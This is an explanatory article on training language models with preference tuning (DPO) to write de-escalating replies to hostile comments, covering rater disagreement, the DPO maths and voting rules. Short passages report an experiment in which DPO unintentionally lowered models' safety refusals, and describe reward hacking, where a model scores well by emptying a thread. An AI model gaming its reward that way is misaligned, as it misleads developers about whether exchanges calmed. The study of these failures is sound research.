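# Training language models to calm hostile online exchanges, and who decides what counts as constructive

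## Hostile exchanges, de-escalation and the meaning of constructive

A hostile exchange is an online conversation in which participants attack each other or a group, not only each other's arguments. Platforms mostly respond by removing comments or barring the people who wrote them. The other option is to reply, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft the replies. Developers can train a model to do this by showing it pairs of replies to the same comment, with the better one marked. Someone has to judge which reply is better, and people disagree about this, depending partly on their culture and partly on which side of the quarrel they are on.

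An invented example shows where they part. A local newspaper reports that a congregation wants to rent the town hall. Under the story, a commenter writes that newcomers of a minority faith "expect us to change everything". Three replies are possible:

- (a) "It sounds as though the town has changed fast for you. Which change worries you most?"
- (b) "That's prejudice. These families asked to rent a hall on Friday evenings. Nobody has asked you to change anything."
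- (c) "Maybe they'd settle in better if the locals weren't idiots like you."

Almost anyone would rank (a) above (c), but people would disagree about whether (a) is better than (b). Reply (a) treats the commenter as a person with a worry and may start a conversation. It also leaves the accusation unchallenged, and a member of the faith who reads the thread sees a neighbour sympathising with the accuser. Reply (b) corrects the claim and publicly supports the newcomers, but it calls the commenter prejudiced, which few people take well. Judges who disagree about the two want different things from a reply, though they may have read both equally carefully.

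### A calm reply and a reply that calms

Reply (b) is counterspeech, which challenges prejudiced speech instead of removing it. Reply (a) hardly counts as counterspeech, since it challenges nothing. Reply (c) is a provocative reply, one that insults, taunts or endorses the attack. Developers use such replies as bad examples in training.

None of these labels describes what happens afterwards. De-escalation means that hostility falls after a reply, so researchers have to look for it in the later comments. A calm reply does not guarantee it. In an example from Reddit in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2023), one user called feminism a hate group. Another answered mildly that most feminists are fine and asked how anyone could use such a strong term. The next comment accused the second user of lying and added a slur. The paper's collection of 34,115 replies to hateful comments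 also contains crude insults after which the thread stayed mostly civil.

The same gap appears in a much larger set of Reddit posts. Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, ran an automatic toxicity detector over 1.4 million opening posts and a sample of five to ten comments under each. About 8% of the posts were toxic, but 53% drew at least one toxic comment. The correlation between a post's own toxicity and the average toxicity of its comments was only 0.26. This correlation is for opening posts and may differ for replies. Still, scoring a reply's wording does not measure whether the reply calmed the exchange.

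### Three definitions of constructive

A reply is constructive if a stated group of judges considers it helpful to the discussion. Researchers have shown those judges quite different material.

*Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) defines constructiveness by traits of the comment itself, drawing on an earlier survey of online users. Those users wanted comments that aim at civil dialogue, stay relevant, address specific points and provide evidence. The researchers then paid crowd workers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia to judge 12,000 comments from the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, with three to five workers per comment. The workers marked good traits, such as evidence, a solution or a personal story, and bad ones, such as sarcasm, disrespect or irrelevance, then gave an overall verdict.

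In a statistical model of the verdicts, lack of substance counted against a comment about three times as heavily as disrespect or provocation did. Encouraging dialogue counted most in a comment's favour. These results suggest that (b) has a good chance of beating (a), because (b) makes a specific point and backs it with a fact, while (a) invites dialogue but a worker could find it lacking in substance.

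One comment in the collection comes close to (b). Under an article about religious accommodation and the separation of men from women, a reader wrote, "Any kind of segregation is abhorrent and cannot be accepted." The crowd called the comment constructive, but a professional moderator disagreed because it left no room for other views. The moderator agreed with the crowd on 87 of 100 sampled comments, and in most of the other cases only the crowd considered the comment constructive.

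To some extent, the workers rewarded views they shared, as agreeing with a comment had a correlation of 0.56 with labelling it constructive. But when the researchers paired a worker who agreed with a comment with one who disagreed, the two gave the same verdict on whether it was constructive 81.2% of the time.

A comment can also argue constructively without being polite. Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017), in *Constructive Language in News Comments*, found toxic language in 17.89% of constructive comments and 21.42% of non-constructive ones, a small difference. In the larger collection, constructiveness and toxicity were practically uncorrelated, though the newspaper had already moderated those comments and few very toxic ones remained.

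Defining constructiveness by text features still leaves open which features to value. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), in its review of linguistic research, reports that constructive comments tend to show disagreement and to hedge less, which favours (b). *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan, 2024) starts from conversational receptiveness, a concept from psychology that describes how far people who disagree signal their willingness to engage with each other's views. Its strategies for writing a more receptive reply include hedging, acknowledging the other person's feelings and asking for more detail. Reply (a) follows two of the three, but it drops the disagreement altogether, which the method was meant to preserve.

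Yu, Blanco and Hong argue that a reply which elicits more incivility is counterproductive, even if it is well argued. They therefore score the conversation that follows a reply, classing each later comment as civil or uncivil and giving uncivil comments four times the weight. Repeat comments from the same user count for progressively less, so ten people each posting one uncivil comment is worse than one person posting ten. The researchers tested the score on 194 pairs of threads where two human annotators had agreed which thread was more uncivil, and it matched their choice 94.3% of the time.

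Under this definition, (a) and (b) can be ranked only after somebody posts them. Their wording gives weak clues. In the same Reddit data, question marks, negations and the word "you" were all more frequent in replies that preceded uncivil threads, and both (a) and (b) contain some of these. The researchers do not claim that these features cause incivility. In a follow-up paper, *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility*, Yu, Arnold and colleagues (2024) tried to predict from the hateful post and the reply whether high, medium or low incivility would follow. The best classifier they trained scored 0.51 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also from 2024, scored 0.42 at best, and always guessing "medium" scored 0.35.

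Threads that go silent are also hard to interpret. Of the 38,041 replies in that follow-up, 51% fell into the medium group, and 92% of those, close to half of all replies, had drawn no further comment. The commenter may have thought again, lost interest or carried on in another thread, and the data don't show which. Excluding the silent threads doesn't solve the problem, because users who received both antisocial and friendly comments came back more often after an antisocial one. The excluded threads might well be those where somebody had been kind.

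**What a community accepts.** By this standard, the people who run or use a site judge what is constructive there. *The New York Times* has employed full-time comment moderators since 2007, and they tag exemplary comments as NYT Picks. According to research that Kolhatkar and colleagues cite, Picks averaged 127 words and other comments 82, so both (a) and (b) look short by comparison. A forum whose members belong to the minority faith might insist on (b) and regard (a) as indulging an insult to them, while a debating forum might well prefer (a).

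Even on one news site, the standard for a constructive comment varies with the subject. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) showed 460 American news readers comment sections in different orders. Putting curious comments at the top made the section under a political opinion piece seem more trustworthy and informative, but readers of the comments under a restaurant guide complained that the curious commenters gave them no information.

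The community's view also affects the outcome measure. Yu, Blanco and Hong chose the four-to-one weight themselves and say that each platform should set its own according to how much incivility it will tolerate.

### The Perspective scores

Much of the research on hostile exchanges measures text with Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Software sends it a comment and receives a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute, an estimate of how likely the text is to have that attribute. The best-known score is toxicity. In 2024 Jigsaw added experimental "bridging attributes", qualities that it associates with constructive dialogue. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, give Jigsaw's definitions, here in paraphrase:

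| Attribute | What the comment does |
|---|---|
| Affinity | Points to interests, motives or an outlook that its author shares with others |
| Compassion | Shows concern or support for other people's feelings |
| Curiosity | Asks for clarification, or follows up, to understand a person or idea better |
| Nuance | Brings in several points of view, or adds useful detail or context |
| Personal story | Supports a statement with a personal experience |
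| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-argued points, without disrespect or provocation |
| Respect | Shows appreciation or deference, or acknowledges another person's validity |
| Toxicity | Is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave |

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and a few other things.

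Reply (a) closely matches the definitions of curiosity and compassion. Reply (b) could count as reasoning, but only if the reader does not take "that's prejudice" as a provocation. In *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), a project with Jigsaw staff, seven American raters labelled comments for several of these qualities and also for moral outrage, which means anger, disgust or frustration at people who break ethical standards. The researchers treat moral outrage as a sign of destructive conflict, so a rater who follows their scheme and sees anger in (b) will count it as destructive, however accurate its facts are.

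The toxicity score can also misjudge replies like (b). In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Perspective scores each text without information about the speaker, the addressee or the message being answered. The errors they collect include counterspeech that the classifier labelled as hateful. They also dispute the definition of toxicity, arguing that one score cannot represent the effect on everyone when toxic content drives some readers away but holds the attention of others. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change, so scores from different years are not safely comparable. When other researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

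Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have published stored scores for 5.9 million texts, so others can keep examining the classifier after it shuts down, but nobody will be able to score new replies with it.

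### How a model learns from replies

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. To write a reply, it picks a probable word, adds it to the text and calculates again. Its developers train it to do this on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet. That writing includes gentle questions, rebuttals and insults, so the model can produce all three.

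Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model by imitation. Developers pair comments with replies they consider good, then adjust the model to make those replies more probable. If the examples resemble (a), the model will tend to produce sympathetic questions. SFT does not use examples of bad replies labelled as bad.

A preference pair consists of a context, here the commenter's sentence, and two replies, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Preference tuning trains the model further on many such pairs so that it favours chosen replies over rejected ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, measures the change against a frozen copy of the model called the reference model.

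The marks come from raters, people who score replies or choose between them. Some developers instead use a model judge, a second language model that rates the replies, and somebody has to decide what that model should reward. The form of the rating also matters. In the conversations that Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed, people rated each answer on a 100-point slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Suppose one rater gives (a) 51 and (b) 50, while another gives (a) 95 and (c) 5. Converting these scores to preference pairs preserves only the fact that each rater preferred (a), not by how much. The pairs also don't record whether the rater cared about tone, evidence or the likely next comment.

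## How preference tuning learns from a constructive and a provocative reply

Suppose a rater in the town-hall example has marked (a), the sympathetic question, as chosen and (c), the insult, as rejected. DPO uses this label to compute the loss, a number that falls as the model's probability of producing (a) rises relative to that of (c). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute its probabilities, to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

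*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss from an assumption about how people choose and a statement of what developers want. The derivation shows that the loss requires less of a model than writing replies like (a).

### From a rater's choice to a loss

The assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every reply y to a context x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and the bigger the difference between two rewards, the more reliably a rater picks the higher one:

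P(rater picks a over c) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, c) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Each reply has only one reward, whoever rates it.

Developers want high rewards, but they also want the model to stay close to the reference model. Reward estimates are only trustworthy for text resembling what the raters saw, and a model that pursued reward without limit could end up giving one high-scoring answer to everybody. So the objective includes a penalty:

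maximise (average reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes reply y in context x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the replies that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

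This problem has an exact solution. With a little algebra, the objective becomes the KL divergence between the model and one particular distribution, plus a term that training cannot change. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best model is that distribution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula takes the reference model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible reply, makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β makes the factor grow quickly with the reward. At β = 0.1, if one reply's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, its factor is e⁵, or about 148, times as large.

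Summing over every possible reply is impractical, which had made the solution hard to use. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the context alone. It is therefore the same for (a) and (c) and cancels in the difference between their rewards, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of the choice the rater made, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

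loss = −log σ( β × [ log π(a | x)/π₀(a | x) − log π(c | x)/π₀(c | x) ] )

Each logarithm inside the brackets is a log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely the model is to give a reply than when training began. The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. To compute it, DPO needs four probabilities per pair of replies, two from the model and two from its frozen copy. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, instead trains a separate model to predict rewards and then improves the language model by trial and error.

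### One pair, worked through

Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default. Logarithms here are natural, so they are measured in nats. A reply whose log-probability rises by 1 nat becomes e, or about 2.72, times as likely.

| | Change in (a) | Change in (c) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| First possible result | +2 nats | −3 nats | 0.5 | 0.474 |
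| Second possible result | −1 nat | −6 nats | 0.5 | 0.474 |

At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log ½ ≈ 0.693. In the first result, (a) has become 7.4 times as likely and (c) a twentieth as likely, as most people would expect from training on the pair.

In the second result, (c) has fallen to about one four-hundredth of its old probability, and (a) has fallen to 37% of its own. The loss is exactly the same as in the first result because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. A developer watching the loss would therefore think training was succeeding, even though the constructive reply had become less likely.

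The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, has one term that raises the log-probability of (a) and one that lowers that of (c). Both terms are multiplied by the weight β · σ(−margin). The sigmoid factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 once the margin reaches 0.5, and 0.88 for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong, with a margin of −2. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

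### When both replies become less likely

The probability of (a) can fall even though one term of the gradient raises it, because both terms act on the same parameters. A change that makes (c) less likely can also make (a) less likely, especially if the model represents the two similarly. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The probability that (a) loses goes to other replies. If those replies are as good as (a), the displacement is benign, and if they are much worse or mean the opposite, Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic.

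They produced both kinds with a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. That was harmless because the probability shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained another model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

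In a second experiment, closer to practical use, Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each request and marked refusals as better. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Nothing in the data favoured compliance, but training the models to prefer one refusal over another had made them less likely to refuse.

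Razin and colleagues attribute the drop in the chosen reply's probability to how similarly the model represents the two replies. Before predicting each token (a word or part of one), a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. They add up these embeddings over each reply, take the inner product of the two sums, which is larger when they point the same way, and subtract the squared length of the chosen reply's sum. Training on sets of pairs with higher scores on this measure lowered the chosen replies' probability more in every model they tried, and training on low-scoring sets raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the effect. When they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for reply length), refusal rates went up. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop in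 probability, but refusal rates rose less.

Other experiments show the same effect. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that observed the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected reply heading towards zero. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots the typical course, in which the chosen reply's probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected reply's falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) found the same course in models that process images as well as text. Part of the reason is the logarithm in the loss. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, driving the rejected reply's probability towards zero lets the margin between the two replies grow without limit, which keeps improving the loss whatever happens to the chosen reply.

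Yet DPO generally improves what models write, which seems inconsistent with good replies steadily becoming less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats, but in many replies the token that fell furthest lost about 10. A few outliers therefore account for much of the fall. If (a) became less likely because of one unusual word, a near-identical question without that word could replace it, and no reader would notice.

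Im and colleagues also illustrate the danger with a model that assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to answers A, B and C. A developer trains it on one pair, with B preferred to A. If the probabilities of A and B both fall, the probability of C rises, even though no rater has seen it. To prevent this, they add a penalty when the combined probability of the two replies in a pair departs from its starting value. With this penalty, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by more than 20% in relative terms on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers to general requests.

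Developers can check a model tuned for hostile exchanges by sampling new replies and reading them. The loss doesn't show whether the probability that (a) lost went to another friendly question or to something worse.

### Choosing the rejected reply

The model may learn very little from a pair whose rejected reply is a provocative one such as (c). Such replies are an obvious choice because insults are easy to find or generate, and nearly every rater will agree on the mark. However, every pair starts with a margin of zero, even if the model would hardly ever have written the rejected reply. If (c) was already extremely rare, making it 400 times rarer lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.437 without changing the probability of (a), and users will see no difference.

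In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a small model, Gemma-3-1B, answer toxic comments from online discussions. They used the raw version of the model because the version tuned to follow instructions "barely shows toxic responses". They sampled five replies to each comment, scored them with a classifier, and paired the least toxic with the most toxic. In a single training run, DPO on these pairs cut the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11%.

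Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, got a very different result from four instruction-tuned models. As a stress test, they prompted the models with ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit, machine-written hate speech, and Perspective scored between 34% and 40% of the outputs as toxic. So a developer can't assume that a chat model has nothing left to learn from an insulting example. Whether it does depends on the model and the comments it will have to answer, and the developer can find out by sampling a few hundred replies.

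The same paper suggests taking the insults from the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues had each model flag its own toxic sentences as it wrote them and produce a clean rewrite, then used the original as the rejected text and the rewrite as the chosen one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this reduced the toxic share from 37.1% to 13.7%, while two ready-made collections of toxic and cleaned-up text reduced it only to 33.6% and 30.7%. The three sources of training data ranked the same way for the other three models, with smaller gaps. A model may be unlikely to write the kind of insult found on Reddit, in which case training against it corrects little of the model's behaviour.

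#### The near miss

Reply (b), the rebuttal, is a different kind of rejected reply because a model may well write it unprompted. Training on a pair that ranks (a) above (b) can therefore visibly change the model's behaviour, teaching it to ask about feelings where it would otherwise have corrected a falsehood. A member of the minority faith might rank (b) above (a), and training would then push the model equally hard in the opposite direction.

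Training on (a) over (c) changes the probability of (b) even if (b) is not in the data, because (b) is civil like (a) and reproaches the commenter like (c). The pair alone does not determine which resemblance will matter more in a given model. A developer who uses only crude insults as rejected replies may therefore end up with a model that avoids reproach in general, even though no rater asked for that.

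Near misses also carry more risk of displacement. Two civil replies to a bigot are a little like two refusals of an unsafe request. Both are the kind of reply the developer wants, and training the model to rank one above the other can make both less likely. None of the work above tested this on hostile threads, and (a) and (b) may be different enough to avoid the problem. Developers could check this before training with the similarity score that Razin and colleagues devised.

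Common practice may produce near misses even when no one plans them. For the models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), developers sampled four answers to each prompt from the model itself, used a judge model to score them, and paired the best with the worst. If the model is already polite, the rejected reply is the worst of four polite ones, and the judge's scores determine whether replies that ask questions rank above replies that correct. For safety data, the best answer had to score above 3 and beat the worst by at least 1 point, and the developers dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other in tokens, so that the model would not learn to prefer a length.

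#### Does the quality of the rejected reply matter?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) report that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than that of the rejected one. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and the win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2. When the best answer was always chosen, the win rate was 36.5% with the worst answer rejected and 33.6% with the second best rejected. When the worst answer was always rejected, the win rate rose from 25.8% with the second worst answer chosen to 36.5% with the best chosen.

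In a further test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers identical and changed only the gap between chosen and rejected. The larger gap added between 0.8 and 1.4 points. This is compatible with the refusal experiment, because they accept that DPO learns next to nothing from two nearly identical replies. They argue that once the two are clearly different, making the bad one worse gains little. On this evidence, a developer with a limited budget should pay for better versions of (a) before collecting nastier versions of (c).

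However, the benchmarks measure general helpfulness, knowledge and mathematics, so their scores would barely reflect whether a model corrects a prejudiced claim or asks a gentle question about it. Swapping (c) for (b) might change how the model treats a bigot without changing any score in the study.

### Weak and strong preferences

Plain DPO ignores the strength of a preference, so it treats the earlier slider ratings of 51 to 50 for (a) over (b) and 95 to 5 for (a) over (c) the same way.

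Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put the strength back. They subtract an offset Δ from the margin:

loss = −log σ( margin − Δ ), with Δ = α · log( score of chosen − score of rejected )

The setting α controls how much the ratings count, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. If α is 0.1, the pair rated 51 and 50 gets an offset of 0, since log 1 is 0, and the pair rated 95 and 5 gets an offset of 0.45. With β at 0.1, the model then needs a gap of 9.5 nats between (a) and (c) to reach the loss of 0.474, which took 5 nats without the offset.

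Amini and colleagues tested this on reducing toxicity with GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small model that was already old at the time. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the version with offsets cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, the difference narrowed. Offsets seem to help most when data are scarce, which is likely for a forum collecting its own ratings. SimPO, a related method, needs no reference model, but it uses the same extra margin for every pair, so it cannot reflect that some preferences are stronger than others.

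In hostile exchanges, raters' strongest preferences will usually be against open insults, so offsets concentrate training on avoiding insults, which is what a polite model least needs to learn. A strong preference means that the rater finds one reply much better than the other, but the model may have little left to learn from the comparison.

Many pairs, by contrast, have a small rating gap. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have scores less than 1 point apart. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, performance declined as the gaps got smaller. Many developers discard such pairs, but Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, still uses them. It applies DPO to pairs at least 0.5 points apart, then uses SFT to train the model to imitate the chosen reply in each remaining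 pair. MixDPO beat plain DPO on three benchmarks scored by model judges.

Imitation suits the dispute between (a) and (b) fairly well because, if raters barely prefer (a), it makes (a) more likely without treating (b) as a mistake. But it still favours (a), and a small gap in average ratings can mean either that everyone found the replies about equal or that two groups had strong, opposite preferences.

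*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also makes use of small-margin pairs, but defines them as pairs whose two replies the model is about equally likely to produce, regardless of how raters judged them. Its method makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. It then combines the results to decide how to update the model. Requiring both movements rules out the second result of the worked example, where (a) fell and (c) fell further. The method improved on existing ones across several model families, again on general benchmarks.

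### The next comment

The DPO loss is calculated from the context, the two candidate replies, the rater's mark and the four probabilities, all of which are available before anyone posts a reply. It doesn't take into account the next comment in the thread, so even if every commenter who received (a) responded more angrily, the loss at a margin of 0.5 would still be 0.474. Preference tuning can make a model write what its raters consider constructive, but this will de-escalate exchanges only if those raters are good at predicting how hostile strangers will react.

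Preference labels can be based on outcomes instead of raters' judgments. A developer could take two replies to the same hateful post and mark the one followed by the calmer thread as chosen. But different people wrote those replies, at different times and perhaps to different audiences, so the wording may have had no effect on how calm the thread was.

Training on a measured outcome is more direct. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes this approach in mathematics and programming, where the model produces several attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a comment thread, the model would write a reply, someone would post it, and software would score the comments that followed, perhaps with the weighted incivility score of Yu, Blanco and Hong.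 That score would replace r(x, y) in the objective. Training could then favor (b) over (a) if (b) calmed a particular forum better, even when most raters would have guessed otherwise.

A model trained on how real threads turn out would learn slowly, because a thread may take days to finish, whereas a program can check a sum at once. Every trial reply would also go to a real person. Only the posted reply has an outcome, so nobody finds out how the same commenter would have reacted to the alternative.

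The model may also exploit the measure, a failure known as reward hacking. For example, if silence counts as calm, a tedious reply that drives everyone from the thread gets the highest score, although a rater who read the reply could reject it.

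## What a model learns when raters disagree

DPO assumes each reply has a single reward, so it treats disagreement between raters as random. That is reasonable when the disagreement comes from lapses of attention, but not when raters choose between (a), the calm question, and (b), the firm rebuttal, because some people would pick the rebuttal every time and could explain why. DPO still turns everyone's ratings into a single model, and for two replies a short calculation shows which model results.

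### From a split vote to near-certainty

Let p be the share of raters who prefer (a) to (b), and let m be the margin, β times the difference between the two log-ratios. Over a large number of ratings, the average loss is

average loss = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = p, which means m = log( p / (1 − p) ). If the reference model finds the two replies equally likely, its probabilities cancel and the margin is just β · log[ π(a) / π(b) ]. The trained model's odds are therefore

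π(a) / π(b) = ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The formula assumes unlimited ratings, a model flexible enough to give any reply any probability, and no replies besides these two.

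Suppose the raters come from two groups. In group M, the town's majority, 70% prefer the question. In group T, the targeted minority, 80% prefer the rebuttal. If 90% of the raters come from M, support for the question is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%. With β at 0.1, different mixtures give these results:

| Raters from M | Raters from T | Support for the question | Trained model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
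| 90% | 10% | 65% | 488 to 1 for the question |
| 70% | 30% | 55% | 7 to 1 for the question |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | Even |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 7 to 1 for the rebuttal |

Each group holds the same opinions in the first and last rows. The developer changes only how many raters it recruits from each group, and that is enough to reverse the model's behavior.

The table also shows how a modest majority becomes a near-certainty. In the first row, 35% of raters wanted the rebuttal, but the model writes it about once in 489 replies. A smaller β makes this imbalance worse. With a 51% majority, the odds in favor of the majority's choice are 1.5 to 1 when β is 0.1 and 55 to 1 when it is 0.01.

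Real training departs from the formula in several ways. The reference model rarely gives two replies equal probability, and its odds multiply the result. If it was 1,000 times as likely to write (b) as (a), even 65% support for (a) leaves (b) twice as likely after training. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled pairs of replies from two small models and found that the reference model usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability, perhaps because longer replies are less probable. They add that stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

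Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026). This strengthens the amplification further, because a 65% majority is recorded as 100%, and the formula then sets no upper limit on the odds.

Amplification is useful if the minority votes are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues make this point about a well-known preference dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, with much of the disagreement probably noise. For disagreements of principle, they propose Soft Preference Learning, which splits the KL penalty in two. One setting, α, controls how varied the model's replies are, and β controls only how closely they follow the reference model. If the reference model gives both replies equal probability, the exponent becomes 1/α. At α = 1, the model would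 write the question 65% of the time and the rebuttal 35%. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when α was that high and that a middle value worked best. At α = 0.2, a reply with 65% support is favored by 22 to 1.

It isn't obvious that anyone wants strict proportionality here either. Each commenter would get a question or a rebuke by lottery.

### A voting rule that nobody chose

With three or more replies, pooled ratings can produce a model that goes against the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is. They prove that fitting one reward per reply to such data ranks the replies by a voting rule called Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged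 over all the other replies.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the lowest loss, each reply's average win rate predicted from the rewards equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reply's reward, so a reply that wins more often must have a higher reward.

Suppose the town-hall thread also includes a bland reply (d): "Change can be hard. I hope it works out for everyone." Suppose too that 55% of raters rank the replies (b), (a), (d) from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them (a), (d), (b).

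| Reply | Preferred to (a) | Preferred to (b) | Preferred to (d) | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) question | – | 45% | 100% | 72.5% |
| (b) rebuttal | 55% | – | 55% | 55% |
| (d) bland reply | 0% | 45% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers the rebuttal to either the question or (d), yet the question wins the Borda count because it beats (d) every time. If raters compared only the rebuttal and the question, DPO with β at 0.1 would favour the rebuttal by 7 to 1. If they also compared (d), rated every pair equally often, and the reference model gave all three responses equal probability, DPO would favour the question over the rebuttal by about 200 to 1.

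In voting theory, (a) and (d) are clones because every rater who places one above (b) also places the other above (b). Clones, which are rare among election candidates, are common among chatbot replies. A developer who samples replies from a polite model may collect a dozen versions of (a) and one of (b), and the versions of (a) that raters like best will benefit from beating the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but someone must first decide how to measure similarity.

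Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. This has some appeal in a quarrel, since a reply that few people object to gives them little to fight about. Critics say it rewards blandness. In hostile exchanges, it can also work against replies that take the targeted group's side, because these will often divide raters.

The rule also rewards lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose the 55% who favour the rebuttal falsely rank (d) above (a). The question's count falls to 45%, (d) rises to 50%, and the rebuttal wins with 55%. An organised faction on a forum could work out this strategy.

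Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the voting rule deliberately. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has compared such rules for decades. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks each set of replies, an explicit rule merges the rankings, and training uses only the merged result. In another, a model learns to predict ratings from a rater's characteristics, and developers combine the predicted ratings of a simulated population representing everyone affected.

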